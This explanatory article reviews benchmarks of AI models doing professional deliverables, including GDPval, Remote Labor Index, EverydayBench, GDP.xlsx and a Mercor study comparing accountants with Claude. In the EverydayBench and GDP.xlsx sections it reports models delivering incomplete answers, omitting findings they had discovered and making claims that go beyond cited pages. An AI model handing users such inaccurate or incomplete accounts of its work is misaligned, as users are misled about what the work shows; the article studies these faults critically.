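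GPT-5 also had to end its response by rating, from 0 to 100, its confidence that the work was correct, complete and well formatted. Reliable ratings would help users decide which deliverables to review most carefully, but the researchers don't report whether GPT-5's ratings were reliable.

### What the prompt fixed

Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, disappeared. The squares may have been characters that the software couldn't display. If so, the rules about special characters and LibreOffice probably helped more than the visual inspection did.

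PowerPoint files improved less. The share with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, even though GPT-5 inspected images of its work 97% of the time, up from 15%. So the model often either missed the errors or couldn't repair them. The published results don't separate these two explanations. This matters because missed errors call for better vision, while failed repairs call for better tools for editing slides.

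The prompt raised graders' preference for GPT-5's work by 5 percentage points. By OpenAI's time formula, that saves a user about 20 more minutes per task, minus the time the extra checks take. It is probably a coincidence that the gain is close to GPT-5's 5.9% rate of labelled formatting errors, since many slide errors remained and the prompt also targeted missing content and wordiness.

Patwardhan and colleagues also let the code that GPT-5 ran fetch material from the web, and had GPT-5 produce four versions of a deliverable, from which a GPT-5 judge picked the best. In the ICLR paper, they credit the 5 points to the prompt and don't give a separate number for either of these changes. On the ICLR poster, they give the 5 points as an example of what reasoning, prompting and better supporting software can do, so the prompt alone may have contributed less than 5 points.

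Choosing among four versions can avoid an occasional mistake, such as a file that fails to save, but not one that GPT-5 makes every time.

### More reasoning, less guidance

The researchers also varied how much reasoning the models did before and during a task. Switching between the low, medium and high settings raised scores by up to 6.1 points for GPT-5 and up to 4.3 for o3. GPT-5 was already on the high setting for the 2025 failure table, so the extra reasoning didn't prevent the missing content and broken layouts counted there.

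In another experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues made the prompts vaguer by cutting them to 42% of their original length on average. They removed details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found GPT-5's work worse with the shorter prompts, and the model struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its win rates aren't comparable with GPT-5's main score.

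The human deliverables were presumably still the originals, made by experts with the full context. An expert who received only the short request might have missed things too, so the experiment doesn't show that people cope better with vague requests. But it resembles ordinary use, in which someone types a short request and judges the result against everything they had in mind.

The checking prompt helps little here, because GPT-5 can't check its work against an instruction that nobody wrote down. Asking the user would help more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the September 2026 model as better at filling routine gaps from context and at asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. GDPval doesn't let models ask questions, so it can't test the second ability.

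### GDPval scores since 2025

Newer models lose to experts far less often. On the ICLR poster, several have win-or-tie rates above 50%, and the best has a rate of about 74%, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5.

That improvement can't have come only from fixing the faults in the 2025 table, because unlabelled losses made up at least 43% of GPT-5's comparisons. The best model on the poster lost only about 26% of its comparisons, so its unlabelled losses must be at least 17 points lower than GPT-5's, provided that the graders applied similar standards. Models seem to have improved on whatever led graders to prefer the expert's work without naming a clear fault. It is less certain whether the named faults became rarer, because a model could in principle have as many of them as GPT-5 and still lose only about 26% of its comparisons.

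For more recent models, OpenAI has used a different measure. Its *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives Elo ratings from GDPval-AA v2, the Artificial Analysis version of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, scored 1,748, against 1,494 for GPT-5.5 and 1,760 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 254-point lead means GPT-5.6 Sol's work should beat GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time. The ratings don't show how often either model's work would match a human expert's.

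The launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives no GDPval score, although it covers dozens of other tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the model on GDPval tasks and found that it took 24 turns per task at its highest effort setting, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5. Taking fewer turns may make the work cheaper or faster but doesn't show that the work is better.

OpenAI was still using GDPval in December 2026, when its *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compared gains on the test with how much businesses used its models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports the result as a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments between GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval and growth in the use of frontier models. With so few departments, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

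None of these later results includes a new breakdown of why models lost. The poster shows its updated scores beside failure findings for GPT-5 and its 2025 rivals, so readers could infer that the newer models fail in the same ways. Evidence about how newer models fail has to come from other tests, which use different tasks and count faults differently.

### Freelance projects

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built *Remote Labor Index* from 240 projects, most of them from online freelance platforms. The work includes architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work.

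In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. Poor quality affected 45.6% of deliverables and incomplete work affected 35.7%; both were far more common than corrupted files. Inconsistencies affected 14.8%, and a deliverable could have several faults. Some agents produced eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, and in some architectural projects the house looked different from one view to the next. The researchers traced many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking required moving through a 3D model or playing a game.

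There was no category for factual errors. That may suit mostly visual projects, but evaluators also spent only 11.4 minutes on each deliverable, so they would probably have missed many wrong figures.

By November 2026, the best score on the same test had risen sharply to 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score alone doesn't show which faults became rarer. Models may have stopped corrupting files but still produce work that looks amateurish, or they may have improved on both.

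### Everyday digital work

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers recent models in more detail. It tested 23 combinations of model, software and effort setting on 77 tasks, such as planning trips, comparing products and doing research for a business. After automatic checks of the explicit requirements and the cited web pages, an AI judge scored each component of the work from 1 to 5. To pass, a deliverable needed at least 85% overall and no component below 3. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each passing 54.5% of tasks.

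The researchers then sorted the reasons for every component score below 5. They compared four high-scoring configurations, the "frontier" group, with six that cost less than $0.15 per task. The numbers below are faults per 100 components. The row for other delivery faults is calculated from the published totals.

| Fault | Frontier | Low-cost |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't look into an unstated need | 7.5 | 12.6 |
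| Looked into the need but didn't report it | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Claim went beyond the cited page | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| Value wasn't on the cited page | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Value differed from the cited page | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Items didn't meet the stated conditions | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Required items or data were missing | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| Selection of data wasn't explained | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Output broke the required format | 1.1 | 8.2 |
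| Other delivery faults, such as files that disagreed | 10.2 | 13.2 |

The low-cost and frontier groups did the same tasks, so comparing them gives better evidence of what stronger models fix than comparing results from two benchmarks. In the frontier group, format failures nearly disappear and missing items are about half as common, but unreported findings are almost as common. In one case, GPT-6.1 Sol discovered that the official US figures for software developers also include testers, but didn't mention this in the table or summary it delivered. The user needed that information to read the numbers correctly.

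Stronger models may leave out more findings partly because they find more. The frontier group's higher rate of overstated claims could likewise result from how faults were labeled. Each component received only one fault label, so a small exaggeration in weaker work may have gone unlabeled when the component had a bigger problem. Most of the frontier group's faults were also minor, with 72% of the affected components scoring 4 out of 5.

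Newer models can still leave a user's unstated needs unmet. One user wanted a quick check of the market before buying a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out for short stays. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property had to be legally eligible but didn't look up whether local rules allowed such rentals. If they don't, the rest of the market research is useless. GPT-5 had a related problem with the shortened GDPval prompts, but the researchers had deliberately removed information from those.

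More reasoning still helps. GPT-6 Sol passed 30% of tasks at its lowest effort setting and 45% at its highest, which cost about five times as much. Its pass rate dipped between some neighbouring settings, but only by one or two tasks.

Huang and colleagues also argue that the software around a model matters. They cite GPT-6 Sol, which passed 39% of tasks in OpenAI's Codex on high effort and 32% in Qwen Code on medium effort. With both on medium, Qwen Code was slightly ahead, 32% to 29%. GPT-5.6 Luna offers a fairer comparison because it ran on medium effort in both tools, passing 22% of tasks in a tool called Goose and 13% in Qwen Code. This suggests that the software makes a difference, though the gap is only seven tasks.

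Comparing these results with the 2025 ones can't show whether omissions have become rarer. In the Remote Labor Index, 35.7% of deliverables were incomplete, while in EverydayBench 3.5 per 100 components lacked required items. These rates are measured in different units, since a deliverable has many components. The work also differs, as an architectural model has little in common with a travel plan.

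### Finding everything in a spreadsheet

Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) examined a few failures in *GDP.xlsx*, and the main fault was also leaving things out. Despite its name, the benchmark isn't part of GDPval. It comes from researchers at Surge AI, a data company, and has 70 workplace questions, each about a complete spreadsheet file. The model answers in text, and an AI judge checks the answer against a list of criteria. An attempt passes only if it meets all of them, so one missing item can fail it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 38.3%, and the median score was 19.3%.

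One task was to list tenancies with rent discounts about to end or with a break option the tenant could use. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 listed six of the nine that qualified. The other three qualified only because of their break options, which were on a separate worksheet. In another task, GPT-6 Astra gave three of the eight codes for recording that a patient is housebound. Neither answer included a wrong item, so a user would have no particular reason to suspect that anything was missing.

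The other two failures also came from evidence the models didn't use. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the wrong electrical cabinet because the right one was labelled only in a diagram pasted into the workbook. GPT-6 Astra stated that a file didn't identify who was handling a product's certification, although another worksheet did.

Garre and colleagues suggest that models should list every worksheet and embedded object before answering, then check the answer against each condition in the request. This resembles the instruction-matching step in OpenAI's prompt but adds a search of the source files. It seems worth trying, though they haven't tested how much it helps.

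Four chosen failures can't show how common incomplete answers are. The low scores also need some caution, because the task writers started from work where AI models had already failed them. But Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same tasks, so newer models seem to be improving at this kind of work.

### Would people have done better?

A perfect score is a harsh standard, and Garre and colleagues don't report how often a professional would reach it. Mercor did test professionals in a study described in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026). It hired 12 licensed accountants, with an average of five and a half years' experience, to complete four simplified month-end accounting tasks. They had to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table.

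The accountants averaged about 37%, and the best reached about 90%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took 30 minutes to three hours. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models left no room for improvement.

These tasks favoured the models. Mercor had designed them to expose AI's mistakes, so they contained many small traps, and one overlooked number could ruin a score. The task writers expected a junior accountant to get only 30%. As Barton acknowledges, the study mostly tested attention to detail, with no colleagues to ask and no accumulated knowledge of the company. Mercor also sells evaluation data, and would benefit from Barton's conclusion that benchmarks should move towards tasks beyond what one person can do.

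Unlike tests that count only the AI's mistakes, the study usefully counted the accountants' mistakes as well. The accountants missed details in files far more often than Claude did.

Models can search a company's accounts perfectly and still miss three tenancies in a workbook. One possible reason is that Mercor's tasks were well defined, whereas most GDP.xlsx requests are short and give no guidance on where to look. GPT-5's trouble with the shortened prompts would be consistent with this. But the two tests also differ in subject matter, scoring and choice of tasks, any of which could explain the gap. Giving models and accountants the same workbooks, once with a full request and once with a short one, would show how much the missing guidance affects each.
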